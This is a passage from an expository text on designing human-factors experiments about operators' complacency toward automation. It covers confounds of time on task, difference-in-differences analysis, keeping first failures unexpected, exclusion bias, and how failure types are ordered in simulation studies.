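Two details of the procedure reduced the confounding. Students in the long groups had breaks of about three minutes between blocks, so the critical failure came near the end of a half-hour stretch in every group. The experimenters also told all students that there would be five blocks, although no group completed five, so nobody could guess that the session was about to end. This matters because people who expect a session to end soon may concentrate harder or stop caring.

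The second experiment had no manual group, but students working by hand in the first improved by 4 points, which gives a rough idea of how much practice might have helped. Subtracting this from the 14-point fall in misses between the short and the long run leaves 10 points. Practice may explain part of the fall, but the fall has a standard error of about 12 points, so chance could explain all of it.

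### Separating the reliable run from the clock

A small formula shows why the length of the run is so hard to isolate. Suppose the experimenter switches the automation on at minute s, it handles r events per minute, and it fails at minute T. The number of reliable trials before the failure is then:

N = r × (T − s)

In the Berlin session, the automation started at time zero (s = 0) and events came once every six minutes (r), so the number of reliable trials (N) could grow only if the failure came later (a larger T). To change the number of reliable trials without changing the time of the failure, the experimenter has to change the event rate or the automation's start time.

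Changing the fault rate also changes how busy the students are. Fitting 20 faults into 30 minutes leaves 90 seconds for each. Students with the most automated aid took about 21 seconds to identify a fault in the first experiment, and the repair took another 60, so they would have about 9 seconds to rest before the next alarm. Spreading 5 faults over two hours leaves 24 minutes between them. The two groups would differ in far more than the number of correct diagnoses they had seen, and the rate of events itself affects vigilance.

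Changing the start is more promising. Consider three groups that meet one fault every six minutes (a constructed design):

| Group | Works by hand | Works with the aid | Correct diagnoses before the failure | Time of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | not at all | 30 minutes | 5 | minute 30 |
| Delayed | 90 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 | minute 120 |
| Long | not at all | 120 minutes | 20 | minute 120 |

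The short and delayed groups have seen the aid give the same number of correct diagnoses, so a difference between their miss rates reflects time on task and practice. The delayed and long groups have worked equally long and handled equally many faults, so a difference between their miss rates reflects the longer run of reliable automation. The weak point is the delayed group's 90 minutes of manual work, which gives more practice at diagnosis than watching an aid does and may tire people differently.

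Rest breaks can also help, because a break should restore alertness without changing what participants have learned about the automation's reliability. An experimenter can give half the participants a rest shortly before a late failure. If fewer of the rested participants miss it, fatigue contributed. If both halves miss it equally often, the long run of reliable automation is the more likely cause, though the break may have been too short. People may also scan the displays afresh after a break, so the failure should come the same number of minutes after the last break in every group.

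The experimenter can also use several failure times instead of two, assigning each participant to one at random. In many vigilance tasks, most of the drop in sensitivity comes in the first half hour, and performance then levels off. If complacency grows with every correct trial, the miss rate should keep rising after that. Using several times also reduces the risk that the result depends on one unusual moment, such as a burst of traffic. To make the times comparable, the experimenter has to move the whole scene along with the failure, so that the displays around it look the same at minute 10 and at minute 60. One drawback is that 100 participants spread over five times leave only 20 at each. And if the run of correct trials and the time on task start together, no choice of failure times can separate their effects.

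### Why manual control is an imperfect comparison

The most direct check on the effects of time and practice is a manual group that meets the same fault at the same moment. In the first Berlin experiment, the fault came after 2 hours and 40 minutes of work, and 7% of the manual group missed it, close to the 9% of faults the group had got wrong over the preceding two hours. Ordinary tiredness is therefore a poor explanation for the much higher miss rate among the aided students.

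To measure a change over time, the experimenter needs manual participants at both the early and late times, and subtracts the change in their miss rate from the change under automation. This works only if time affects both groups in the same way. Some of its effects are probably the same in both. *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* (Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research showing that detection declines over time in both manual and fully automated driving.

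But steering and watching are different kinds of work. A driver who has held a lane for two hours is tired from continuous effort, which researchers call active fatigue. Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues, in *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, describe it as the most frequent form of fatigue in manual driving. A driver who has watched a car hold its own lane has had almost nothing to do. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* points to signs that monotony and passive monitoring also lower vigilance, separately from any depletion through active work. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) titled their paper *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. If they are right, subtracting the manual group's increase corrects too little, and the remaining difference reflects extra tedium as well as complacency.

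Whether that is a flaw depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know if a system becomes more dangerous during a shift should leave the tedium in the experiment, because the automation causes it and drivers will miss hazards whatever the mechanism. A psychologist who is studying whether a long record of success teaches people to stop looking needs to remove it. The remedies also differ, since shorter shifts or more to do would help against tedium, while practice with failures would help against misplaced trust.

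The manual group also gets different information about the fault. A pilot flying by hand may feel a control fault through the controls, but one watching the autopilot has to read it from a display. This difference affects the level of the miss rate more than its change over time, but it can distort the change too, as the example below shows.

Other comparison groups are better matched in some respects. *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared monitoring with and without computer aiding. Both groups in such a design watch a screen, so they should tire in more similar ways, although the unaided group has more to look for. Another option is a group whose automation varies in reliability, as in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. These participants monitor the same system for just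 as long but never experience a long run of steady performance. Comparing them with a steady-reliability group can show what steady reliability does over time, but it can't compare first failures, because the late failure is not their first.

Experimenters can't take the correction for time on task from the general vigilance literature either, so they have to measure the effect with their own task. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the vigilance decrement and the tasks that researchers had used to study vigilance in driving, and major differences between simulator and on-road studies.

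### Subtracting the manual increase

The subtraction is simple but needs many participants. In an invented example, an experimenter randomly assigns 80 people to four groups of 20, and each person encounters one failure.

| | Early failure | Late failure | Late increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 0.20 (4 of 20) | 0.30 (6 of 20) | 0.10 |
| Automation | 0.35 (7 of 20) | 0.60 (12 of 20) | 0.25 |

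Looking at the automation groups alone, the experimenter would say that the longer run raised the miss rate by 25 points. But the manual groups also got worse by 10 points, and no automation can have caused that. If time affects both groups equally, the part that belongs to automation is:

(0.60 − 0.35) − (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.15

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. It contains the uncertainty of all four miss rates, because the variances of independent estimates add even when the estimates themselves are subtracted. Each cell contributes p(1 − p)/20, so the standard error is:

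√[(0.16 + 0.21 + 0.2275 + 0.24) / 20] = √0.0419 ≈ 0.20

The estimate of 0.15 therefore has a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.55. If 9 people instead of 12 had missed the late failure under automation, the estimate would be exactly zero. By the usual calculation, the experimenter needs about 290 people per cell, or nearly 1,170 in all, for 80% power to detect a true difference of 0.15. Comparing only the early and late automation groups would take 62 people per group.

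Testing each increase separately doesn't avoid the problem, because those tests compare each increase with zero, while the claim is that the increases differ from each other. With 80 people per cell and the same miss rates, the increase under automation is clearly significant (0.25 with a standard error of 0.08), and the increase under manual control is not (0.10 with a standard error of 0.07). Many readers would conclude that time harms only people who use automation, but the difference between the two increases is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.10, which is not significant.

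The answer also depends on the scale. The experimenter can use the odds of a miss, which are the number of people who miss divided by the number who detect, instead of the proportion who miss. Many statistical models for yes-or-no responses use the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, so equal steps on their scale multiply the odds by the same factor. In the example, the odds of a miss rise from 0.25 to 0.43 under manual control, a factor of 1.71, and from 0.54 to 1.50 under automation, a factor of 2.79.

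On the odds scale, time alone would have raised the automation group's odds of a miss from 0.54 to 0.54 × 1.71 = 0.92, a miss rate of 0.48. On the scale of proportions, time alone would have raised the group's miss rate from 0.35 to 0.45. The observed rate was 0.60, so automation accounts for 12 percentage points on the first scale and 15 on the second. The difference in log-odds is 0.49 with a standard error of 0.99, so the evidence looks even weaker.

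In this case the two scales at least agree on the direction. With other miss rates they don't:

| | Early | Late | Increase in proportion | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.11 |
| Automation | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.86 |

Time harms the people with automation three times as much as the people without it when the effect is measured in proportions, but less when it is measured in log-odds. Both calculations are correct, and a larger sample would not resolve the discrepancy.

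The experimenter should choose between proportions and log-odds before seeing the data, based on the purpose of the experiment. An airline that wants to know how many more failures its crews will miss late in a flight needs proportions, because every extra miss counts the same. A researcher who assumes that tiredness multiplies everyone's odds of a miss by the same factor should use log-odds, but the data from four cells can't test that assumption.

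The two scales always agree on which group got worse by more if either the early miss rate is the same with and without automation or the manual miss rate doesn't change between the early and the late failure. An experimenter can use pilot tests to look for a fault that is equally noticeable in both conditions early in the session, though automation may make every silent fault harder to notice from the start. Thorough training beforehand and regular breaks make a constant manual miss rate more likely, and they leave smaller practice and fatigue effects to subtract.

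## Keeping the first failure unexpected

A well-timed failure is of little use if the participant already expects it. This problem is acute in aviation because simulator time is expensive and experimenters want to see each crew deal with several kinds of trouble. Foyle and Hooey developed their procedure after meeting engineers who had made opposite mistakes. One would consider unexpected events only in the last trial, fearing that they would contaminate the routine data. The designers of two alerting systems planned an alert in all or about 90% of trials to avoid wasting simulator time on uneventful runs. Pilots in such a test would soon expect an alert every time.

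### Building and placing the events

Foyle and Hooey's procedure has four steps. First, experimenters list the interactions worth testing: unexpected changes in the surroundings, dealings with other people, dealings with other equipment, and failures of the system under evaluation. Focus groups of experts and future users suggest examples and rate how critical each one is. Second, the experimenters look for the psychological problem behind the critical examples, such as complacency, then design an event to bring it out and a measure of the response. Third, they rate how much each event is likely to disrupt its own trial and later trials, which can suffer if the crew loses trust in the system. Finally, they use these ratings to decide when in the session each event occurs.

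Foyle and Hooey applied these steps in simulations of pilots taxiing with new cockpit displays:

| Event | What it tests | Disruptiveness | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller sends the aircraft to the wrong concourse | Complacency | Low | Controllers often amend clearances, and this one corrects the error after 45 seconds if the crew has not noticed |
| Stop lights appear on the taxiway | Awareness of the scene outside | Moderate | The pilot has to brake hard, but one who misses the lights suffers no consequence and gets no feedback |
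| An aircraft that is missing from the moving map crosses ahead | Complacency and trust | Moderate | The pilot has to brake hard, but blames the known limits of airport surveillance and not the map |
| The captain's display shows a wrong route | Cross-checking between crew members | High | The crew may argue and lose trust in the display |

Mild and moderate events go into the main part of the session, where 80 to 90% of the trials are nominal. With so few surprises, participants tend to use the system normally instead of hunting for faults. Foyle and Hooey keep nominal and off-nominal trials separate so that a sudden stop does not distort the average taxiing speed. To save time, they put two events into each off-nominal trial, with the milder one first. If a crew taxied as fast just before an event as in the nominal trials, it was probably working normally when the event occurred.

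Some events have to appear in training as well as in the experiment. Taxiway stop lights, for example, are not standardised, so a pilot who had never seen them might not know to brake, and the braking times would mean little. Pilots need no explanation of what to do when an aircraft crosses their route. Foyle and Hooey keep these crossings out of training because pilots who meet more than two or three in a day start to look for them, and the task changes from taxiing to avoiding collisions.

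The most disruptive event goes in the final trial. Wickens and Long (1995) did this by placing another aircraft on the runway in the last trial, after keeping the runway clear in all the earlier ones. Because each participant responds only once, this trial has the low statistical power that Foyle and Hooey warn about.

This procedure is better for evaluating a whole system than for measuring a first failure. In a hypothetical session of 20 trials, the crew meets six surprises before the final trial, two in each of three off-nominal trials. If one of them is the aircraft missing from the map, the crew has already seen automated equipment give a wrong picture, even if they blamed something else. The wrong route is then the first failure of the captain's display but not the first automation failure of the session. An experimenter who needs it to be both has to limit the earlier events to things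 like fog or stop lights, or leave them out.

### How participants come to expect a failure

Participants begin to form expectations when they read the recruitment notice. Someone who signs up for a study on "detecting automation failures" arrives expecting the automation to fail. A consent form has to cover the tasks and the risks, but it doesn't have to reveal when a tool will fail.

Some researchers mislead participants outright. In *It's not what you think*, experimenters told participants that they would test three prototype robots, but everyone drove the same robot each time. In *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, a study of bystanders, the researchers claimed to be assessing a studio for social gatherings, then had actors portray cues of a sexual assault. Critics argue that people cannot fully consent to a study they have been misinformed about. Defenders accept deception if the findings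 matter and an honest design could not answer the question, but they expect researchers to reveal it as soon as possible and to let participants withdraw even then.

Experimenters can usually keep the first failure unexpected without making false statements. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the experimenters described an aid with 90% reliability as highly reliable but "not perfect", which is true and doesn't reveal when the aid will fail. To check the wording, an experimenter can give the form and the instructions to a few people who will not take part and ask them to write down what they think will happen. If several predict a breakdown, the text reveals too much.

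The effects of describing automation too cautiously may be hard to undo. *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* reports that people told the automation was worse than it was kept underrating it throughout experiments lasting several days, while people told it was better than it was judged it accurately after the first day. The groups differed little in how they used the automation, so the lasting doubt may affect answers to questionnaires about trust more than it affects behaviour.

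Training can also lead participants to expect the failure. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants searched sonar images for mines with the help of an automated detector. Before they used it, the experimenter showed them examples of its correct answers, misses and false alarms. This is fair preparation for a study of reliance, but everyone had seen the detector err before the first real trial. Researchers can check for this by recording every automation error that each participant met, saw or heard described before the critical failure. Participants can learn to handle faults without seeing an aid fail if they practise by hand, as the Berlin students did on their first day.

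Unrelated earlier failures, such as a simulator freeze or an eye tracker that needs a restart, can also raise suspicion. The experimenter can compare participants' behaviour in the nominal trials before and after such an incident. If they open more readings afterwards and never return to their old pattern, they have probably become more watchful. Repeating failures on purpose causes a different problem. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* points out that drivers who repeatedly meet the same few failures may become highly practised at responding to them.

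Questionnaires can lead participants to expect a failure. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, paused a simulated air traffic control task every three minutes to ask participants about their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. Only 20% of the pauses came before an automation failure, so a pause was not a sign that a failure was coming. In an experiment with a single failure, asking about trust may itself make participants suspect that the automation is unreliable. To test for this, the experimenter can leave out the questions for a randomly chosen half of the participants and see whether that half misses the failure more often.

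Participants also talk to each other. Students on the same course or pilots at the same airline can give away the secret in one sentence. A miss rate that falls over the weeks of data collection would be only weak evidence of a leak, because it takes many participants to detect even a large difference between two miss rates, so it is worth asking each participant directly what they had heard beforehand. Testing all conditions in parallel, rather than one after another, also means that a leak will affect them about equally. A full explanation at the end of each session lets more people know the secret, but the ethical case for deception depends on revealing it quickly. Laboratories often compromise by explaining everything immediately and asking participants to keep quiet until the study is over.

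Even participants who have heard nothing about the failure may suspect one, reasoning that they would not be paid just to watch a machine work perfectly for two hours. A long reliable run gives them more time to become suspicious, and the final trial is an obvious place to expect a failure. Manzey and colleagues announced more blocks than they ran so that participants would not know which block was the last. Researchers usually check for suspicion after the session by asking participants what they thought the study was about, and only then whether they had expected a failure.

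It also helps to ask participants when they became suspicious, because a suspicion that began with the failure itself does no harm. After four sessions in which people talked to a prototype digital assistant, *Personally speaking* asked them whether and when they had suspected that they were dealing with a human. But it asked after revealing the deception, and people who have just learned the truth may wrongly remember having guessed it, so it is safer to ask before explaining anything.

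### Excluding suspicious participants

Excluding participants who say they were suspicious, because the failure was not unexpected for them, can bias the analysis. Participants answer the question about suspicion after they have caught or missed the failure, and that result can affect their answer. Someone who caught it may sincerely remember having been on guard, while someone who missed it has little reason to say so.

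In a constructed example, 50 participants meet a failure that none of them expected, and 20 miss it, a miss rate of 40%. Afterwards, 9 of the 30 who caught it and 2 of the 20 who missed it say they had expected it. Excluding these 11 people raises the miss rate to 18 of 39, or 46%. If the miss rate under manual control is 20% and the experimenter excludes nobody there, the first-failure effect grows from 20 to 26 percentage points, entirely because of hindsight.

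Excluding participants who were genuinely suspicious can also bias the results. If watchful people are more likely to become suspicious, excluding them leaves a less watchful automation group, while the manual group keeps its watchful members. A group with a long reliable run will probably lose more people than a group with a short one, so the two are no longer comparable despite random assignment. An experimenter who decides what counts as suspicion after seeing the results can also unintentionally raise or lower the miss rate.

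The main analysis should therefore include everyone, with a second analysis that applies an exclusion rule fixed before data collection. Someone who does not know which participants missed the failure should classify the answers. The experimenter can also stop the session for some randomly chosen participants just before the failure would have occurred and ask them what they expect to happen, so that hindsight cannot affect their answers. If 4% of them expect a failure, but 22% of the people who experienced one say they expected it, most of the reported suspicion is hindsight. The drawback is that the participants who are stopped early never give a first-failure response.

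Withdrawals after the debriefing can bias the result in the same direction as hindsight or in the opposite direction. A pilot who has just landed on top of another aircraft in the simulator has more reason to withdraw than one who avoided it. If more of the pilots who missed the aircraft withdraw, the miss rate among the remaining participants will be too low. Researchers have to respect the decision to withdraw, but they can report how many people withdrew from each condition.

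### Setting expectancy by instruction

Instructions can spoil a first-failure experiment, but Bowden and colleagues used them as the experimental treatment. Earlier research had mostly varied the automation reliability that participants experienced. Many operators, however, work with systems so reliable that they seldom see one fail, and they still need to know when a failure is more likely.

Griffiths and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, describe a version of the air traffic control task. Participants accept aircraft into a sector, hand them off as they leave, and look for pairs that will pass too close to each other. The more automated tool resolves such a conflict by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher and adds an entry to a log. When it misses a conflict, nothing on the screen indicates the miss, and the two aircraft keep converging until the participant intervenes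 or an alarm signals that they are too close.

In the single-failure experiment, some participants worked without the tool. The instructions led participants to expect either constant or variable reliability, and the tool missed the conflict at a time when they expected its reliability to be either high or low. Participants detected the failure better when they expected low reliability, and trusted the tool more when they expected high reliability. Their trust also rose with time on task before the failure, so the instructions did not cancel out the effect of what they saw.

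The tool lowered participants' reported workload and left them feeling less engaged, but they did no better on the parts of the task it did not handle. A common explanation for missed failures is that people sensibly move their attention from a reliable tool to their other work. If these participants had done that, their other work should have improved, though that work may have been too easy to show any gain.

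A long run without failures lowers participants' expectancy of failure, but it also tires them and gives them practice. Instructions change what participants believe, while the traffic, the tool and the session length can stay the same. The difference that Bowden and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that expectancy by itself affects detection, even in people who have never seen the tool fail.

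Instructions can also raise the expectancy of failure for one period and lower it for another, whereas a long run of successes in a typical experiment can teach participants only that failures are rare. This matters outside the laboratory, where a controller may know that a tool handles certain traffic badly without having seen it fail that day. Bowden and colleagues suggest that operators in the field form expectations like this, tied to the situation.

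Telling people that a tool is currently less dependable comes close to telling them to watch it, so some may check more because they think the experimenter wants them to. The design also does not show how much the expectation of failure falls after 20 or 200 correct trials. To estimate that, an experimenter could vary the run length and instructions between groups and, just before the failure would have come, ask some participants in each group how likely they think a failure is.

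### Who still counts as unexposed

Telling participants that automation can fail has a very different effect from letting them experience a failure, as Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) found in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, using the simulated life-support system from the Berlin experiments. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following the instructions. They told all the students that the diagnostic aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. The training included ten faults. The aid detected all of them for half of the students and missed two for the others. The students in the second group had to write down every fault, and the experimenter told them after each training unit how well they had done, so they knew the aid had missed some.

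In the test that followed, the aid diagnosed nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. At the next miss, three faults later, the figures were 22% and 18%, so a single miss in the test had brought the warned students roughly level with the others.

The groups were very small, so the true effect is probably smaller than the measured one. The percentages fit 8 of 10 and 2 of 11 students at the tenth fault, so the counts seem to leave out a student or two from the warned group. The pattern is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a general warning prepares people for a failure. Since every student received the warning, the experiment cannot show whether it helped a little.

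This supports defining a first failure by what participants have experienced rather than what they have heard. People who have experienced a failure in training no longer count as unexposed, even if the training was short and the test is a separate session. Training and test took place on the same day, so the experiment does not show how long the protection lasts.

The last fault in the test complicates this rule. The aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. The two groups did about equally badly, although by then every student had been through two misses in the test and half had met two more in training. Before the first miss, the students who had met misses in training looked at more readings during quiet periods (19 a minute, against 14), but both groups checked only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues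 recall that Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) found the reverse pattern after wrong diagnoses in training, which made students check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

People evidently learn to distrust the function that failed, not the whole system. Someone who has seen only missed alarms may be about as vulnerable to a wrong diagnosis as a newcomer. Researchers who call a wrong diagnosis a first failure should therefore say whether participants had seen no failures at all or just no wrong diagnoses, and their records of earlier errors need to show which function failed each time. Training departments likewise cannot count on one demonstration to prepare operators for every kind of failure.

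### Naive participants and professionals

Students who have never seen the simulated system can be naive about its failures, but they also lack experience with the work. A student may miss a fault because they trust the automation too much or because they don't know enough about what a healthy system looks like. A control group that does the task manually helps to separate these causes, but it cannot show how an experienced operator would have behaved.

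Professionals who know the work also know that systems fail. Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, so the setting is a cue to expect a failure. In the pooled flight-simulator data, first events inside the cockpit were no harder to detect than later ones, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to pilots' prior expectations.

Some of this expectancy belongs in the experiment. A controller who distrusts a tool in heavy traffic does so at work as well as in the simulator, so an experiment that removed that distrust would overestimate the miss rate. Expectancy that comes from being in a simulator should be kept low, because it makes professionals look safer than they are on an ordinary shift. An experimenter can reduce it by running several uneventful sessions first, so that participants no longer expect an emergency in every session.

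Foyle and Hooey's procedure relies on pilots' professional experience. They expect mild and moderate events to have little effect on later trials because pilots have already met such events in real operations. An amended clearance or an aircraft missing from the map would be new to a student, and might make the student suspicious for the rest of the session.

Professionals may still count as unexposed if the automated function is new to them. The Berlin results suggest that general knowledge of failure, or experience with a different function, gives limited protection. The experimenter can also use professionals' knowledge of context by asking a separate panel of controllers to rate how likely the tool is to fail in different kinds of traffic. Some participants can then experience the failure in conditions the panel thought safe, and others in conditions it thought risky.

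The harder problem is recruiting enough professionals. A laboratory might compare conditions with a large sample of students, then test a few professionals to see whether their miss rate is similar. With only eight or so pilots, it could detect only a large difference, and the comparison would be weaker still if a rumour or careless briefing led even one or two of them to expect the failure.

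## Separating the effect of being first from the effect of the failure type

Experimenters with few participants often want to test each one on more than one failure, and they usually vary the failure type, meaning what goes wrong. The students in Bahner and colleagues' study seem to have learned to distrust only the function that had failed, so the type affects both how easily people miss a failure and what they learn from it.

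Studies of decision aids mostly use two types of failure. With missing advice, the aid gives no recommendation when it should, and people who have stopped monitoring the system have to work out the fault unprepared. With wrong advice, the aid gives an incorrect recommendation, and people who follow it show automation bias. If every participant sees wrong advice first and missing advice later, a difference between the two miss rates could come from the order, the type or both.

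### How the order of the types changes the result

In a constructed example, the true miss rates are:

| Failure type | First failure | Later failure | First-failure effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing advice | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wrong advice | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Being first adds 15 percentage points for either failure type, and wrong advice adds 25 points over missing advice whether it comes first or later. A laboratory that tests wrong advice first and missing advice later observes only two of the four rates, and finds a gap between the first and later failures of 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40. A laboratory that uses the reverse order finds 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, and might conclude that experiencing a failure makes people worse at catching the next one.

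Each gap mixes the two effects:

wrong advice first: 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40

missing advice first: 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10

Neither laboratory can recover the 0.15 from its own data, because each has one number and two unknowns. Testing a thousand people would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The error can go in either direction. An experimenter who follows Foyle and Hooey's advice to save the most disruptive event for the end may well put the wrong-advice failure last, which in this example would hide the first-failure effect completely.

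### An experiment with a fixed order

Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used a fixed order of this kind in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, which tested whether people handle automation failures worse at five in the morning than at five in the afternoon. The 49 participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system like the one in the Berlin experiments. An aid named each fault and listed the steps for managing it. The experimenters had warned participants that the aid could fail.

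The aid was right in the first two blocks. Ten minutes into the third block, it gave a wrong diagnosis and wrong steps. It was unavailable when a fault occurred one minute into the fourth. A master alarm announced every fault.

| | Correct advice | Wrong advice (first failure) | Missing advice (second failure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repairs, as a share of all repairs attempted | 89% | 17% | 66% |
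| Time the system spent out of its safe range | 85 seconds | 177 seconds | 130 seconds |

Accuracy was 49 points higher at the second failure, when the advice was missing, than at the first, when it was wrong. The participants may have learned from the wrong advice to rely on themselves, or working without advice may be easier than working with bad advice. They also took more diagnostic steps before a repair when the advice was missing, but this fits both explanations, because they had no diagnosis to accept.

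How often participants checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels is also weak evidence against learning. If the wrong advice had made them more watchful, they should have checked more often before the next fault, but they checked less often as the session went on. The evidence is weak because the last fault came only a minute into its block.

The fixed order did not undermine Clegg and colleagues' comparison of morning and afternoon groups, because both groups met the same failures in the same order. Their results also show that wrong advice is hard to resist. Participants tested at five in the morning took more diagnostic steps when the advice was wrong than when it had been right, whereas those tested in the afternoon took the same number in both cases. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. As in Berlin, some people evidently looked at the evidence and still accepted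 the wrong diagnosis.

An earlier study from the same laboratory, *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* (Clegg, Vieane and colleagues, 2014), varied the instructions to make some participants feel more engaged and accountable. The first failure of the aid still impaired diagnosis and management significantly, and the instructions made little difference.

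### One failure type for each group

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) separated failure type from the order of failures by giving the two types to different people. Participants ran a process-control simulation. Those with a decision aid first had several trials in which it worked perfectly, so that they came to depend on it. The aid then failed unexpectedly, giving one group no advice and another group wrong advice. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

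When the aid was correct, participants diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and reported a lower workload. The failure worsened all three. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. When the advice disappeared, participants took longer and lost some accuracy, which Wickens and colleagues interpreted as a sign of complacency.

Earlier studies had compared wrong with missing advice from decision aids, but participants' expectations also differed between the two types. For example, a participant who has already encountered missing advice is on guard when wrong advice arrives. Participants may also come to expect the kind of error that an aid makes more often. In the 2015 experiment, neither aided group had seen the aid fail, and both had completed the same run of correct trials, so differences in prior expectations can't explain why they responded differently. In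 the constructed table, this is the comparison between the two first-failure rates, 0.30 and 0.55.

What participants know does differ once the failure occurs. They can see that the aid has failed when the advice window is empty, but a wrong recommendation looks just like a right one. This difference is part of what makes wrong advice dangerous, so an experimenter would usually want to keep it.

The control group helps to show what causes the extra misdiagnoses. Suppose 20% of people misdiagnose the fault without an aid, 30% when the aid's advice is gone and 55% when it is wrong (constructed figures). Having relied on an aid adds 10 points to the error rate, and the false recommendation adds another 25. The 10 points may not all be due to complacency, because the control group has been diagnosing faults by hand all along and the aided groups have not. Thorough manual training beforehand,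 as in Berlin, reduces this difference in practice.

The experiment compares first failures with manual control but not with later failures. It therefore can't show whether wrong advice is still worse than missing advice after people have experienced an error, or whether people become more careful about wrong advice after they have seen the advice disappear.

In alerting systems, researchers had already found that false alarms cause more trouble than missed alerts, and the 2015 result suggests that decision aids also do more harm when they give wrong advice than when they give none. Even so, an aid should sometimes give advice it is uncertain about. Assume that people always succeed when the advice is right, and that an uncertain recommendation is wrong with probability w. With the constructed rates for first failures, the miss rate is 0.55w if the aid gives the recommendation and 0.30 if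 it withholds it. Withholding is better only if w is above 0.30 / 0.55, or about 0.55.

For people who have already encountered both types of failure, the threshold falls to 0.15 / 0.40, or about 0.38. An aid designed using only the first-failure rates would therefore give experienced users too many doubtful recommendations. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate its lower confidence when conditions are uncertain. That option would have its own miss rate, which would have to be measured in another group of participants.

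### Two aids that fail separately or together

Missing advice can also mean different things depending on what else the participant is using. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, gave 192 participants a single automation failure in simulated air traffic control. One aid, with a lower degree of automation, highlighted aircraft in conflict and near-misses and left participants to resolve the conflicts by hand. The other, with a higher degree, resolved conflicts itself. Participants had one aid or both:

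| Aids available | What failed | Miss rate compared with the resolving aid alone |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | (reference) |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting kept working, participants with both aids detected the resolving aid's failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those with only the resolving aid. Among participants with both aids, the miss rate was 23 percentage points higher when the highlighting failed too than when it kept working. All participants were meeting their first and only failure, so order does not explain these differences.

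Bowden and colleagues conclude that participants relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. An aircraft pair without a highlight probably looked safe, which would make a missing highlight in effect wrong advice that there was no conflict. In the life-support simulation, by contrast, the master alarm was already red, so nobody could take an empty advice window to mean that all was well. Missing advice may have done less harm there for this reason. Researchers classifying a failure should therefore ask what participants take the absence of advice to mean.

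The group with only highlighting did worst, which also goes against the usual expectation that people cope better when a less automated aid fails. One experiment can't overturn that expectation, which concerns averages across many tasks.

If the groups were equal, each had 48 people, and the 8-point difference is about four people. A difference of four people would not be significant by Fisher's exact test at any base rate, so the faster detection is the better evidence that reliable highlighting helps. The 42-point difference is about 20 people and is much harder to attribute to chance.

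### Which real failures the laboratory types represent

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) proposed a taxonomy of automation failures to help researchers choose what to simulate. *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as three categories of difficulties that automation causes for people, plus a separate category for human and organisational slips. In the first three categories, elementary failures are isolated failures of a component, systemic failures arise from how equipment, logic or functions interact, and breakdowns in human-automation interaction are failures in how people and automation work together.

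Van Paassen and colleagues argue that these categories rest on visible symptoms, and propose another set based on how the automation works:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A sensor, actuator or power supply fails | A camera stops working |
| Design-induced | The automation works as programmed, but in a situation its designers did not foresee | When a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX, a device opened the cockpit door to relieve the pressure, and the door blocked a lavatory |
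| Coordination | People cannot follow what the automation is doing, or it acts on information they lack | A car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and the driver has no quick way to override it |
| Systemic | Several automated functions interfere with one another | On a Turkish Airlines flight that crashed, the autothrottle cut power as if landing while the autopilot was still flying |

The missing advice in the life-support simulation resembles an elementary or basic failure, because a function is lost. Wrong advice is harder to classify. A real aid might give a wrong diagnosis because of a broken sensor, a flaw in its logic or a situation its designers had not imagined, but in the laboratory the experimenter scripts the wrong output and there is no underlying fault. When both aids fail together in the air traffic experiment, it looks like a systemic failure, but no common fault links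 them. Laboratory aids also tend to do one job in one way, so participants have little chance to misunderstand which mode the automation is in, as often happens in coordination failures.

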